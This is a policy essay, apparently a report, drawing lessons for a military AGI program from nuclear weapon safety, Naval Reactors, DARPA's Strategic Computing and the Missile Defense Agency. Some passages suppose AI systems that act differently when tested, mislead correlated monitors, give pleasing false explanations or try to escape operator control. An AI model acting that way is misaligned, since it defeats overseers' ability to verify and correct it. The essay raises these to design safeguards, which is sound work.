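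In 1957 the military began to receive weapons with the nuclear material sealed inside. These were ready at once and used the material more efficiently, but their safety now depended on keeping the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation low.

The resulting requirement is called "always/never". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president orders it, and never at any other time. *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (Brewer, 2018) calls the first half reliability and the second half safety. The two conflict because a switch that blocks an accidental detonation can also stick in wartime and block an ordered one.

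Engineers eventually put numbers on both halves. Stevens gives these limits:

| Requirement | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|
| The weapon works in wartime (a goal from the early 1950s) | 1 in 100 per use |
| No accidental nuclear detonation in normal storage and handling | 1 in 1 billion over the weapon's life |
| No accidental nuclear detonation in a fire, crash or similar event | 1 in 1 million per accident |
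| No nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT if the high explosive goes off at any one point | 1 in 1 million per detonation |

Carl Walske, the chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, issued the second and third limits in March 1968 after consulting Sandia. The previous requirement was one in a million, but nobody had specified what that probability applied to. If it applied to each weapon in a stockpile of 10,000, the chance of an accidental detonation somewhere would be about 1 in 100, which Walske thought politically unacceptable. At one in a billion per weapon, the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. That a Pentagon official tightened the standard is evidence against the idea that only civilians cared about safety. Walske expected the new limits to add no time or cost to weapons development, which proved optimistic.

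The last limit in the table is the one-point safety standard. In many nuclear weapons, high explosive surrounds the nuclear core, and detonators set it off at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly. A bullet or a fire would most likely set off the explosive at only one point. The standard requires that the bomb then produce almost no nuclear energy, though the explosion could still scatter plutonium, as happened after bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

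The standard's original wording left a loophole. Stevens describes a case in which an explosion starting at one particular point had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield, and an accident had perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the explosion there. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, so the weapon seemed to pass. In April 1968 the Pentagon closed the loophole by requiring one in a million for *any* point, assuming that the explosion had already started there. Designers could no longer meet the standard by arguing that an explosion was unlikely to start at a dangerous point.

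### Coded locks

The safety limits did not deal with people who wanted to set off a weapon without permission. In December 1960 members of Congress visited Europe and came back worried about American weapons assigned to allied forces. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went with them, knew of a coded switch Sandia had developed for demolition charges and saw that it could lock the weapons.

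Three high-level committees studied the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons, and some members thought guards were enough. The military services also objected to the lock's original name, "prescribed action link", and had it changed to "permissive action link". On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons supporting NATO.

Sandia kept the locks separate from the safety switches because the two had to be released at different times. A crew needs to unlock a weapon soon after the order arrives, or it may be too late to use it. The safety switches should keep blocking detonation for as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is on its way to the target. If one device did both jobs, unlocking the weapon early would also remove its protection against detonating in a crash on the runway.

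A permissive action link, which prevents anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon, resembles the control that the military would want over an AGI. But the link doesn't make the weapon less likely to detonate accidentally in a fire. An AGI program could likewise tightly restrict who can use its system while the system itself remains unreliable.

### Why the services resisted

Stevens took part in many of these disputes, and we know the services' side mostly from his account. But he gives their reasons, and some of them were good.

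One military objection to safety devices was that they might stop a weapon from working. In 1958 an Air Force study group warned that someone who knew the circuits of a new missile warhead could detonate it with a handful of equipment. Sandia's Robert Peurifoy added switches that would stay open until they sensed the forces of flight. An Army captain, Samuel Skemp, objected that they might interfere with the arming equipment as the warhead re-entered the atmosphere. His point was fair, and Sandia turned the switches around so that they responded to the launch instead. The Air Force group endorsed the switches, but the Army never accepted that they were needed.

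Pride was also a factor. Sandia's engineers called the switches "goofproofers", and Air Force officers told them that the service had no "goof-off" personnel, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which obtained Stevens' history through a records request.

Money was another reason. Sandia thought it was too easy to arm a bomb from inside an aircraft and designed a better control, but the services at first declined to pay for it. Safety improvements had to compete with new weapons for funds, and Pentagon officials later preferred replacing old weapons to refitting them. Eric Schlosser (2013) describes Peurifoy's long campaign for refits in *Command and Control*.

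In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton bombs. One came down by parachute and went through most of its arming sequence. It did not detonate because one switch was in the safe position, according to Sandia reports published by the National Security Archive. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have helped in such an accident. The Air Force was due to install it but had not yet done so.

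The services' most persistent concern was speed. In the late 1970s a new bomb, the B61-5, had two separate safety devices. One needed a coded signal, which the F-4 fighters that were to carry the bomb in Europe were too old to send in flight. The ground crew could either send the signal on the runway or bypass the device with a switch on the bomb's case. The Air Force chose to bypass it when loading the bomb, so aircraft on alert would stand for long periods with only the other device protecting the bomb. Sandia argued that the crew could wait until the last opportunity before takeoff and still meet the schedule. It lost the argument, partly because the F-4 was about to be retired from the mission.

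Officers see a minute's delay in an alert at every exercise, but they see the benefit of a safety device only in an accident that may never happen. This is the incentive problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, and it can arise even when no one is reckless. The problem can get worse in a crisis, when the danger of an accident is probably greatest. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan found that the Air Force rushed its first Minuteman missiles onto alert during the Cuban missile crisis and improvised ways around normal launch safeguards. He also argued that secrecy and the wish to avoid blame kept the military from learning from its near-accidents.

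### Civilians who put schedules first

Civilian ownership did not solve this problem. In 1954 a Sandia engineer, Del Olson, found a fault in a switch meant to keep a warhead safe. Robert Poole, a Sandia vice president, made it clear that fixing the fault must not delay delivery. Olson's team fixed it without causing a delay.

In the mid-1960s another Sandia engineer, Tom Brumleve, wrote a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety". He compared the number of staff assessing whether weapons would work with the number assessing whether they were safe, and found a large gap. Managers recalled the memo, but the argument continued, and in 1968 Sandia created a nuclear safety department under Stevens.

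His team burned and crushed weapon parts to see how they failed. The tests led to a design that combined "strong links" with "weak links". A strong link blocks electricity from the detonators until it receives a distinctive coded signal. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to work and that fails early in a fire. The weapon should therefore stop working before the heat can damage the strong link.

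Putting these parts into older weapons took much longer than inventing them. In February 1974 Sandia's senior managers rejected a proposal to refit four older types of bomb. Some argued that refitting them would suggest Sandia had made mistakes and would spend money on old weapons instead of research. Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, nevertheless wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission that November, recommending that the military retire or refit seven types of weapon. Until it did, he wanted aircraft to carry them on alert only where national security absolutely required it.

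Stevens says officials responded mostly by delaying. Donald Cotter, a former Sandia engineer who had championed safety switches in the 1950s, now chaired the Military Liaison Committee. He reacted angrily when Sandia showed him the burned parts. His opinion may have reflected his job more than his training.

The longest delay concerned the warhead on the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52s carried. A review panel warned in 1988 that the chance of a nuclear accident would remain "unacceptably high" until officials dealt with the problems. In 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories told Congress they were concerned, and the *Washington Post* reported the dispute. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney then had the missiles taken off the bombers, about 15 years after Sandia first raised the issue.

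The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation. This may mean that the services judged the risk about right, or that everyone was lucky at Goldsboro. Either way, shared control gave people outside the military the knowledge to see a problem and a formal right to object, but it worked slowly and depended on the military to keep them informed. In the 1950s the Air Force put bombers on alert with nuclear capsules already aboard, and the commission found out only when the capsules began to cause reliability problems.

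### Naval Reactors

Shared control has worked best with the Navy's reactors. Naval Reactors is the office responsible for the nuclear power plants in American warships, from design to disposal. The plants drive 11 aircraft carriers and 66 submarines, nearly half the Navy's major combatants, according to Naval Reactors (2025).

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer, built the naval reactor program from 1949 while running both the Navy's nuclear power branch and the corresponding branch of the Atomic Energy Commission. When one organization moved slowly, he could write to it as an official of the other, and sometimes answer his own letter. He stayed for more than 30 years and personally interviewed the officers who would operate the reactors.

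President Reagan preserved the arrangement in an executive order on February 1, 1982, just after Rickover's forced retirement. The order gives the director an eight-year term and requires the president to approve the appointment (Reagan Library, 1982). A naval officer in the post is nominated for the rank of full admiral. The secretaries of the Navy and of energy can end the term early only if both agree. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the same person must head the office in both departments and have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion. A later law, *50 USC 2406*, gives the director direct access to the energy secretary.

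Directors of Naval Reactors tend to stay in the job for a long time. Admiral Frank Caldwell served from August 2015 to January 2024 (Randall, 2024, *Naval Reactors Conducts Change of Command*). Most officers would have changed jobs three or four times in that period.

The director's power to halt operations comes mainly from the authority to set and enforce safety standards for the reactors. Crews are examined regularly, and a crew that fails badly may have to retrain before it can run its ship's reactor again. A captain can argue that a mission is urgent, but the director's career does not depend on the captain's opinion.

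The Navy counts more than 7,000 years of reactor operation without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. Most of the evidence comes from the program itself, but a serious accident would be hard to hide for decades. The Soviet navy had several serious reactor accidents, including one in 1985 that killed ten people during refueling. Soviet reactors also had different designs, so institutions can't explain the whole difference in safety.

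Even in the naval reactor program, the need for a system to always work could conflict with the need for it to never cause an accident. The submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a leak had probably caused the reactor to shut down automatically, leaving the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. The slow, cautious procedure for restarting the reactor was meant to protect it, but may have contributed to the loss of the ship. The program later made the procedure faster.

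Rickover also had an easier problem than Stevens. Sailors live close to the reactor, and a ship whose reactor fails cannot fight. Safety and readiness therefore mostly require the same things, such as good welds, accurate logs and well-trained operators. A bomb's safety switch, by contrast, does not help the crew carry out its mission. AGI safety would probably resemble reactor safety when failures are obvious to users, and bomb safety when they are rare or hidden.

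### What an AGI program could borrow

The double appointment would be the easiest feature to copy. One person could be responsible for an AGI program's safety in both the Pentagon and a civilian agency, perhaps the Energy Department, which already oversees the weapons laboratories. Neither could remove that person without the other's agreement. An eight-year term seems long in a field where systems change every few months, and a director's technical knowledge could become outdated, but it would avoid the rapid turnover of ordinary military posts.

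One objection to copying the whole Naval Reactors model is that the office both builds reactors and judges their safety, without licensing by civilian regulators. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Naval Reactors under Rickover avoided the worst of this conflict because it understood its reactors very well and suffered directly if they failed. An AGI office would not understand its systems that well, so it should probably also have an outside reviewer.

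Sandia's practice suggests that such a reviewer needs a vote, an employer's protection and enough engineering knowledge to be right. Stevens lists management support, independence and technical skill, and considers skill the most important. In 1967 Sandia had a voting member, Bob Reed, on the safety group for an underground nuclear test in New Mexico. Reed objected to a plan to remove a mechanical safety device before lowering the explosive into the ground. The test was postponed for changes, and the rival laboratory's test director tried and failed to have Reed removed from such groups.

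The weapons program also treated safety as a threshold. Under Stevens' rule, no design could enter service until it met the safety limit, and being safer than the limit earned no extra credit. Only designs that met it could compete on cost, size or weight. This avoids much of the trouble with bonuses in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because a team cannot make up for poor safety with better performance. For alignment, though, somebody would have to set the limit and find out whether a system met it.

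The analogy with nuclear engineering is weakest when it comes to showing that failures are rare enough. If engineers run *n* trials without a failure, they can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, so supporting a limit of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Sandia could not run that many crash tests on bombs, so it relied on physics and on separate safeguards. If two safeguards each fail in one accident in 1,000, and they fail independently, both fail in one accident in a million. But if the same fire can destroy both, they may fail together in as many as one accident in 1,000.

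Unlike Sandia, an AI laboratory could run three million trials, but the results would apply only to situations like those in the trials. A system that recognized a test might also behave differently elsewhere. A reactor can surprise its operators, but it doesn't behave better because an inspector is on board. Separate safeguards for an AI system might not be independent, because a system that learned to mislead one monitor might also mislead a second monitor trained on similar data.

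The revised one-point standard is still a useful model for the requirement. The Pentagon told designers to assume that the explosive had gone off at the worst point and then show that the bomb stayed safe. An AGI program could assume that a system will try to escape its operators' control and require its developers to show that the safeguards would hold. The developers could not honestly promise that the odds of failure were below one in a million. But they could no longer pass by arguing that the system is probably well behaved, since its behavior is what they understand least.

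## DARPA and the Strategic Computing program

An AGI program would have to begin with research, whereas the engineers who made nuclear weapons safer worked on existing designs. The Pentagon usually sends its riskiest research to DARPA, which tried to build intelligent machines in the 1980s through a ten-year program called Strategic Computing. That program is probably the closest the department has come to an AGI program, although nobody used the term at the time.

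### How DARPA works

The United States created DARPA in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027, about 17 percent more. The agency has about 220 government employees and spends roughly $20 million a year for each of them. Nearly all of that money goes to outsiders because DARPA has no laboratories of its own.

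Almost half of DARPA's employees are program managers. They are typically scientists or engineers who join for three to five years, propose a program, choose teams from companies and universities to carry it out, and drop the teams that do badly. Tyler McQuade, now the deputy director, was a chemistry professor who arrived as a program manager in 2013 and left in 2017.

DARPA pays for research until a team has shown that an idea can work. Someone else, usually one of the military services, then has to turn it into equipment. If no service wants the result, it may go no further.

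This arrangement makes it easy to try strange ideas and to stop funding bad ones, since there is no permanent research staff to protect. But the people who know why an experiment failed eight years ago have usually left.

### Why a research program acquired three military products

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance microchips, computer design and AI software together. He drew the plan as a pyramid with chips and shared facilities near the bottom and machine intelligence at the top. He expected useful products to emerge but thought it unrealistic to predict which ones. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to get the money from Congress and wanted products that generals and legislators could picture.

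*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) covers this argument and the program that followed. DARPA commissioned the history and then withdrew its support. The official responsible thought that a favorable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one. Roland and Shiman never got full access to the agency's files, and they found some of their best documents in former employees' garages and attics. Their book is still much better evidence than DARPA's own publicity.

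Cooper won the argument. While Kahn was in the hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist who had just joined the agency, lead a rewrite. The resulting plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), offered one application to each of the three large services:

- The Army would get the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot scout that could plan a route and drive it without help.
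- The Air Force would get the Pilot's Associate, a computer assistant that would monitor a fighter's systems and advise on tactics.
- The Navy would get a battle management system to help the commanders of an aircraft carrier group assess the enemy and compare plans.

DARPA had technical reasons for choosing applications. Each was supposed to "pull" the research by demanding abilities that were difficult but feasible, and to test laboratory methods at a realistic scale. Working with all three services would also make it easier to hand over the results. But the applications also helped sell the program. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper's success in Washington largely to his willingness to name specific products. Cooper also played up a Japanese program to build intelligent computers, though he privately thought the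 Japanese were far behind.

The computer engineers Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett dissented when a Pentagon advisory panel reviewed the plan. Brooks thought it favored the glamorous over the doable, and Everett thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than faster computers.

For the first three years, DARPA budgeted $48 million of a planned $295 million, or about 16 percent, for the applications. They had a much larger influence on the schedule, because they were the part of the program that Congress and the services could see. They also started at the same time as the research they were meant to use. An engineer building the robot scout in 1985 had to use whatever vision system was available then, not one that a university might invent in 1988.

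### What demonstration dates did to the robot scout

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the eight-wheeled Autonomous Land Vehicle, which found the road with a video camera and later a laser scanner as well. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, it drove 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds. The next demonstration was due six months later, at up to three times the speed, and DARPA soon added a yearly preview of each main demonstration.

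Seeing a road was much harder than anyone at DARPA or Martin had expected. Shadows and dirt on the pavement confused the vehicle, as did autumn sunlight glittering on pebbles in the tarmac. One program ran quickly but assumed the road was perfectly flat. Another could handle hills but failed on curves, and a version that could handle both ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

Because another demonstration was always approaching, Martin's engineers concentrated on the exact abilities it required. They ran more than 400 tests in the two months before the June 1986 demonstration. DARPA had also intended the vehicle to be a test bed for university researchers, but it was usually needed for rehearsals. Experiments that might fail were unwelcome because a public failure could have damaged support in Congress for the whole program. Chuck Thorpe, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University,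 feared that its scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

The vehicle's early results looked respectable beside the targets. According to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), DARPA wanted road speeds of up to 10 kilometers an hour in 1985 and 80 by 1990. The vehicle averaged about 3 in 1985 and reached 20 in 1987. Off the road, it managed between 3.5 and 5 kilometers an hour against a 1987 target of up to 5, and completed about three-quarters of its runs.

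However, the testers had chosen cross-country routes that had no obstacles too small for the vehicle to detect. This sensibly protected an expensive machine and the people near it, but it makes the speeds weak evidence of how the vehicle would have done on unfamiliar ground. Developers in an AGI program would face the same temptation to demonstrate a system only on tasks where they expect it to behave well.

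In November 1987, the day after a successful demonstration, a visiting panel reviewed the work. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's efforts but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and canceled the vehicle the following April, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase alone.

Carnegie Mellon had meanwhile been building its own research vehicle from a Chevrolet van. The university had offered to supply two for less than $1.2 million, but budget cuts left it with one, called Navlab, which at first moved at 10 centimeters a second. Its builders could accept that speed because they had no public demonstrations to pass. By 1991 a Carnegie Mellon neural network, a program that learned by watching a person drive, could steer on roads at more than 80 kilometers an hour. DARPA had wanted that speed by 1990, but Strategic Computing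 had mostly discounted neural networks.

Alignment researchers in a Pentagon program would benefit from the same separation. They would need their own copy of the system, enough computing power to experiment on it, and freedom from having to produce something for the next briefing.

### The pilot's assistant and the Navy's planning system

The Pilot's Associate suffered from too much attention. In March 1988 a team led by Lockheed gave a demonstration that Carl Lizza, an Air Force captain and scientist on the program, considered the program's high point. DARPA, under political pressure to deliver usable products, then told the Air Force to stop experimenting and prepare a system for an existing aircraft. The engineers switched to more conservative software. The final demonstration in 1992 was officially an "unqualified success", but Lizza called the behavior of the cockpit displays "anything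 but intelligent or intuitive". No such system had entered operational use by the end of the decade.

The Navy's battle management program did best of the three. One part, installed at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii in 1986, tracked which ships were ready for duty and helped assign them. It did in 90 minutes what took the staff about 15 hours, and by 1987 the staff were using it routinely. Roland and Shiman attribute much of this success to the Navy's involvement from the start. Navy officers tested early versions on work they already had to do, and the developers made the changes they asked for.

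The Army had no comparable need for a robot scout. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, and so an easy target. He had misunderstood the purpose of a research vehicle, but DARPA needed officers like him to want the result. Alignment research could face the same difficulty. A service will readily adopt software that saves 13 hours of staff work, but it won't adopt a method for detecting deception until it is persuaded that a system may be deceiving it.

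Secrecy hampered even the Navy's program. Carnegie Mellon researchers without security clearances built another of its systems, which went to sea on the carrier *Carl Vinson*. The Navy removed the classified information each time it sent the software back, so the researchers had to improve the system using invented data, without seeing the real information it used. Alignment researchers who could not see how a military AI system was used would be similarly handicapped, and probably more so, because odd behavior often makes sense only in context.

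### Why the money moved to faster computers

The first reason was broad spending cuts. Congress cut defense research in late 1985, and a new deficit law then required further cuts across the government. President Reagan protected his missile defense program, so the rest of the Pentagon had to absorb more of the cuts. DARPA had planned to spend $150 million on Strategic Computing in 1986 but had only about $104 million available.

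Forced to choose what to save, Stephen Squires, who managed the research on computer design, cut the work on prototype machines by less than 4 percent and the rest of his program, including general software and programming tools, by 86 percent. The prototypes were already under way, and a half-built computer is hard to abandon. But in 1993 the GAO criticized DARPA for overemphasizing hardware while the software was still too primitive to make the machines useful. This is a fairly clear case of prototypes crowding out other research, even under a manager who understood the technology very well.

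Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, had a different reason for moving money away from AI. He thought the field lacked basic ideas that no amount of funding could guarantee, and he compared pursuing it to rowing to the moon. He preferred to find and back fields that were already advancing. His office's spending on AI and robotics, including work outside Strategic Computing, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

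Schwartz's skepticism was reasonable. Many of the AI projects relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and these worked poorly outside the narrow tasks they were designed for. He also started small programs in machine learning and neural modeling, which were closer to how AI later developed. But a manager who funds only work that is already advancing would have trouble justifying alignment research, where it is often unclear for years whether there is any progress.

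Computers with many processors working in parallel were advancing quickly, and Squires aimed for a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second. By the early 1990s this had replaced machine intelligence as the goal. DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988. The program's accounts closed in June 1993, and Congress never asked what had happened to the work on intelligent machines.

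### Two verdicts on Strategic Computing

The program failed on its own terms. Roland and Shiman conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence because its parts never combined into a working system. Computer vision and expert systems, which had seemed the most promising fields, were the greatest disappointments. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. Seven people led DARPA between 1983 and 1993, including one acting director, and most of those who had planned the program were gone by the end of 1985.

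Strategic Computing did fairly well as an investment in computing. Its work on speech recognition and natural language understanding met or exceeded the plan's goals. By 1987 one system could recognize 1,000 spoken words with 95 percent accuracy, although it took ten seconds to process each second of speech. DARPA also paid for a service that let university researchers design their own chips and have them made. The agency estimated that Strategic Computing had helped about 100 people earn doctorates by 1988. A logistics planning program from the later years reportedly saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI, but that claim is hard to check and comes from people with an interest in it.

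Parallel computing has lasted best of the program's technologies, since every frontier AI model now trains on thousands of processors working together. DARPA deserves some credit for showing that such machines could be practical. But today's AI chips descend mainly from video game graphics processors, and Thinking Machines, the company most associated with DARPA's parallel computers, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

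Both verdicts seem right, but they don't matter equally for an AGI program. Taxpayers still buy something useful when a program aims at machine intelligence and instead produces better chips and 100 new computer scientists. But such by-products would do little to make up for a program that aimed to build an aligned AGI and built an unaligned one.

The analogy is weak in one important way, because nobody in the 1980s knew how to produce general intelligence by adding computing power. DARPA had to join separate programs for vision, speech and planning, whereas a modern laboratory trains one large model to do many tasks. Incompatible parts would therefore be less likely to cause a Pentagon AGI program to fail. But the program would face much the same pressure from demonstration deadlines, impatient sponsors and departing managers.

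### DARPA's research on trustworthy AI

DARPA has since run several programs on whether people can rely on AI systems.

| Program | Began or announced | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI (XAI) | 2017 | Whether people understand a system's decisions, and work better with it, when it explains them |
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) | 2019 | How well a system performs when someone feeds it inputs designed to fool it |
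| In the Moment | 2022 | How closely a system's choices in medical emergencies match those of trusted human experts |
| AI Quantified | 2024 | How far mathematics can guarantee a system's abilities beyond the cases in a test |
| SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) | 2025 | Whether specialists posing as an enemy can defeat AI-equipped vehicles and aircraft |
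| CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) | 2026 | Whether systems that combine machine learning with formal logic can justify their answers with checkable proofs |

XAI ended in 2021. In a retrospective, its former manager, David Gunning, and colleagues reported that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. These findings about users are useful, but they don't establish that an explanation is true. A system could learn to give reasons that people like while basing its decisions on something else.

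GARD dealt with a different kind of deception, in which a person deceives the machine. Someone might put a printed patch on a truck so that a camera system no longer recognizes it. The program produced shared software for testing defenses against such tricks, and DARPA passed the software to the CDAO. SABER extends this work to equipment in the field, and its teams may combine misleading images with hacking or radio jamming. Both programs assume that the threat comes from an enemy, so a system that pursued the wrong goal without enemy interference could pass all their tests.

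In the Moment comes closer to alignment, a term its researchers use. They study decisions with no agreed right answer, such as which of two badly wounded soldiers to treat first. They measure how closely an algorithm's choices resemble a particular person's, and whether people are more willing to delegate to an algorithm that resembles them. This work addresses part of what people intend, but it does not test whether a capable system would make the same choices when it believed nobody was checking.

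AI Quantified may be the most valuable of these programs for alignment in the long run, because it aims to cover cases that nobody has tested. Suppose a system succeeds in 9,900 of 10,000 trials. A tester can estimate its success rate in similar conditions, but a mathematical guarantee might also cover conditions the tester never tried. Such a guarantee always depends on assumptions. If it assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests and in use, it cannot show whether that is true, which is what alignment researchers most want to know. CLARA's proofs could help people check individual answers, but a correct proof does not show why a system pursues a particular goal.

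Much of this work would be useful to alignment researchers, though none of it is alignment research in the full sense. It also overlaps with the Pentagon's policy on responsible AI, under which AI systems should be reliable and governable. DARPA chose sensible problems for a military buyer, whose main worries are confused operators and clever enemies. It would have to redirect the research if the system itself became the main source of danger.

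DARPA's spending on this work is hard to compare with its spending on AI capability because the agency often funds the two together. In 2018 it announced AI Next, a campaign worth more than $2 billion over several years. The campaign covered reliability, security and explanation as well as more efficient AI and new kinds of reasoning, and the announced total did not separate the two.

### What DARPA would have to change to run a laboratory

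The most obvious obstacle is the size of DARPA's budget. The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for AI computing infrastructure in fiscal 2027, nearly as much as DARPA's entire budget for 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*. All the money would come through reconciliation, a special budget procedure that Congress does not use every year. A laboratory that trains frontier models needs new computing power continually, so DARPA would need a larger and steadier source of funds.

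DARPA would also have to employ researchers and engineers directly, probably in the thousands, and keep them much longer than it keeps program managers. When a new model behaves strangely, staff will often need to know how its predecessors behaved and what the trainers changed. If the people responsible left every four years, much of that knowledge would go with them. DARPA could keep short terms for the managers of its other programs and appoint the head of the laboratory for eight years, as the Navy does with the head of its reactor program.

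DARPA would also have to change how it hands over results. It normally finishes its part and lets a military service take charge. But the laboratory that trained a frontier model would understand it better than any commander using it, and new problems would keep appearing after deployment. DARPA would therefore need the staff to monitor its models in use and the authority to withdraw them, which would give it a permanent operational role that it has largely avoided.

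The agency would also need a stricter way of admitting failure. Roland and Shiman suggest that Congress should require a review at the end of any research program on this scale. For an AGI laboratory, the end would be too late, so outside reviewers would have to see the results during training, including those that embarrassed the agency.

After so many changes, DARPA would lose most of what makes it good at its present job. It would probably do more for alignment by paying outside teams to study the problem while another organization ran the laboratory. A four-year program is long enough to test one method for detecting hidden goals, and DARPA is unusually willing to fund methods that may not work. The teams would need access to the most capable models and clearance to see how the military used them. They would also need someone to adopt their methods, preferably an office with the power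 to delay a deployment.

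## The Missile Defense Agency: a new entity freed from the usual rules

If DARPA only funded research, the Pentagon would need another organization to run an AGI laboratory, and it could create one, as it did for missile defense. In 1957 Defense Secretary Neil McElroy suggested a missile defense project modeled on the Manhattan Project, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance (2022), which campaigns for such defenses. The Eisenhower administration chose a less sweeping option and gave the work to the new agency that became DARPA. In 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld established the Missile Defense Agency and freed it from many of the procedures that slow other weapons programs. That freedom is much of the appeal of a new entity for AI, as it is for Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command.

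### What Rumsfeld changed

Missile defense used to follow the normal rules. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization worked under the department's standard acquisition directives, and the under secretary for acquisition reviewed its programs at set milestones. On January 2, 2002, Rumsfeld renamed it the Missile Defense Agency and ordered "non-standard approaches" to both requirements and acquisition. The change had several practical effects:

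- Commanders no longer set technical requirements that a system had to meet before the Pentagon could buy it.
- The agency's director could set deadlines and decide when to hold reviews and tests.
- The agency could move money from one missile program to another.
- The director could pay for research through other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most federal procurement rules.

Government Executive's *Shield of Dreams* (2005) called this authority unprecedented, but Rumsfeld kept some checks. A council under the deputy secretary had to approve any fielding, production decisions were supposed to rest on "credible testing", and the agency could stop work that gave poor results.

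The independent test office lost influence. The watchdog group Project On Government Oversight complained in its 2002 critique, *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight*, that the office had to negotiate for test data piece by piece. Thomas Christie, who ran the office, told Congress that he expected to be able to do his job. But he said his role differed from the one he had for aircraft such as the F-22, which his office had to evaluate before they entered full production.

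### "Capability-based" and "spiral" development

Under the "capability-based" approach that Rumsfeld ordered, engineers build the best interceptor they can with the technology they have, and the agency then describes what it can do. Nobody sets a performance requirement in advance, so an interceptor that stops five warheads out of ten hasn't failed, as it would have if commanders had required it to stop eight.

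"Spiral" development means fielding an early version and improving it in stages. The agency called its stages blocks and named them after years, such as Block 2004 and Block 2006.

There were good reasons for both ideas. Commanders who write requirements before anyone knows what is possible tend to ask for too much, and then wait many years for it. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2003) agreed that programs do best when they improve a product gradually, but said the agency should show that each technology worked before building it into a block.

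An AGI program run this way would have no standard for alignment unless someone outside the program set one. Its managers could describe each system accurately, including its undesirable behavior, and field it anyway. The nuclear weapons program, by contrast, required every design to meet a safety threshold.

### Fielding by 2004

A ground-based interceptor is a large rocket that carries a "kill vehicle" into space. The kill vehicle finds the incoming warhead by its heat and destroys it by crashing into it. On December 11, 2002, a test failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. Six days later President Bush announced that the United States would field its first interceptors by 2004.

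At a Pentagon briefing that day, a reporter pointed out that three of the eight intercept tests had failed and asked Rumsfeld why he was confident the system would work. Another said the radar the system would eventually need did not exist yet. The Pentagon planned to field ten interceptors in 2004 and ten more in 2005, according to the *Defense Department Briefing Transcript* (2002).

The agency lowered the first interceptor into a silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, in July 2004. That December it tried to launch one of the new interceptors against a target for the first time, but a software fault stopped the launch. In February 2005 another interceptor stayed in its silo because a support arm failed to move out of the way. Neither fault involved the kill vehicle, and engineers could fix both fairly easily. But testers usually find such faults before a weapon goes on duty, and these interceptors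 were already on duty.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) reports that in this first block, the agency fielded equipment sooner than planned, but less of it, and exceeded its $6.7 billion cost goal by about $1 billion. The overrun would have been larger if the agency had not deferred some work to the next block. Because flight tests had slipped, the agency could not verify how well the system performed. The president had set the fielding date, so when work ran late, the agency delayed tests rather than fielding.

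### A new kill vehicle and its repairs

The interceptors hit their targets in three tests between 2006 and 2008. By then the agency was introducing a newer kill vehicle, which it began putting into silos before the new version had intercepted anything. Its first two intercept attempts, in January and December 2010, missed. The January test, which cost about $200 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *$40-billion missile defense system proves unreliable* (2014), failed even though the testers knew the target's size, speed and expected path. Engineers traced the December failure partly to the guidance system.

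The agency then suspended deliveries. GAO reported in 2012 that the cost of showing in flight tests that the new version worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. In July 2013 a third test in a row failed, this time with the older kill vehicle, which had been deployed for nine years. The newer one did not hit a target until June 2014, when about ten were already in silos.

Repairs had to compete with new production. In March 2013 the secretary of defense had announced that the number of interceptors would grow from 30 to 44 by the end of 2017, which gave the agency another deadline. GAO later found that the agency had increased the risk to the forces relying on the system by putting new interceptors ahead of fixing those already deployed. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors*, the agency planned to leave known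 thruster problems unfixed to stay on schedule. It responded to doubts about reliability by saying that crews could fire more interceptors at each warhead.

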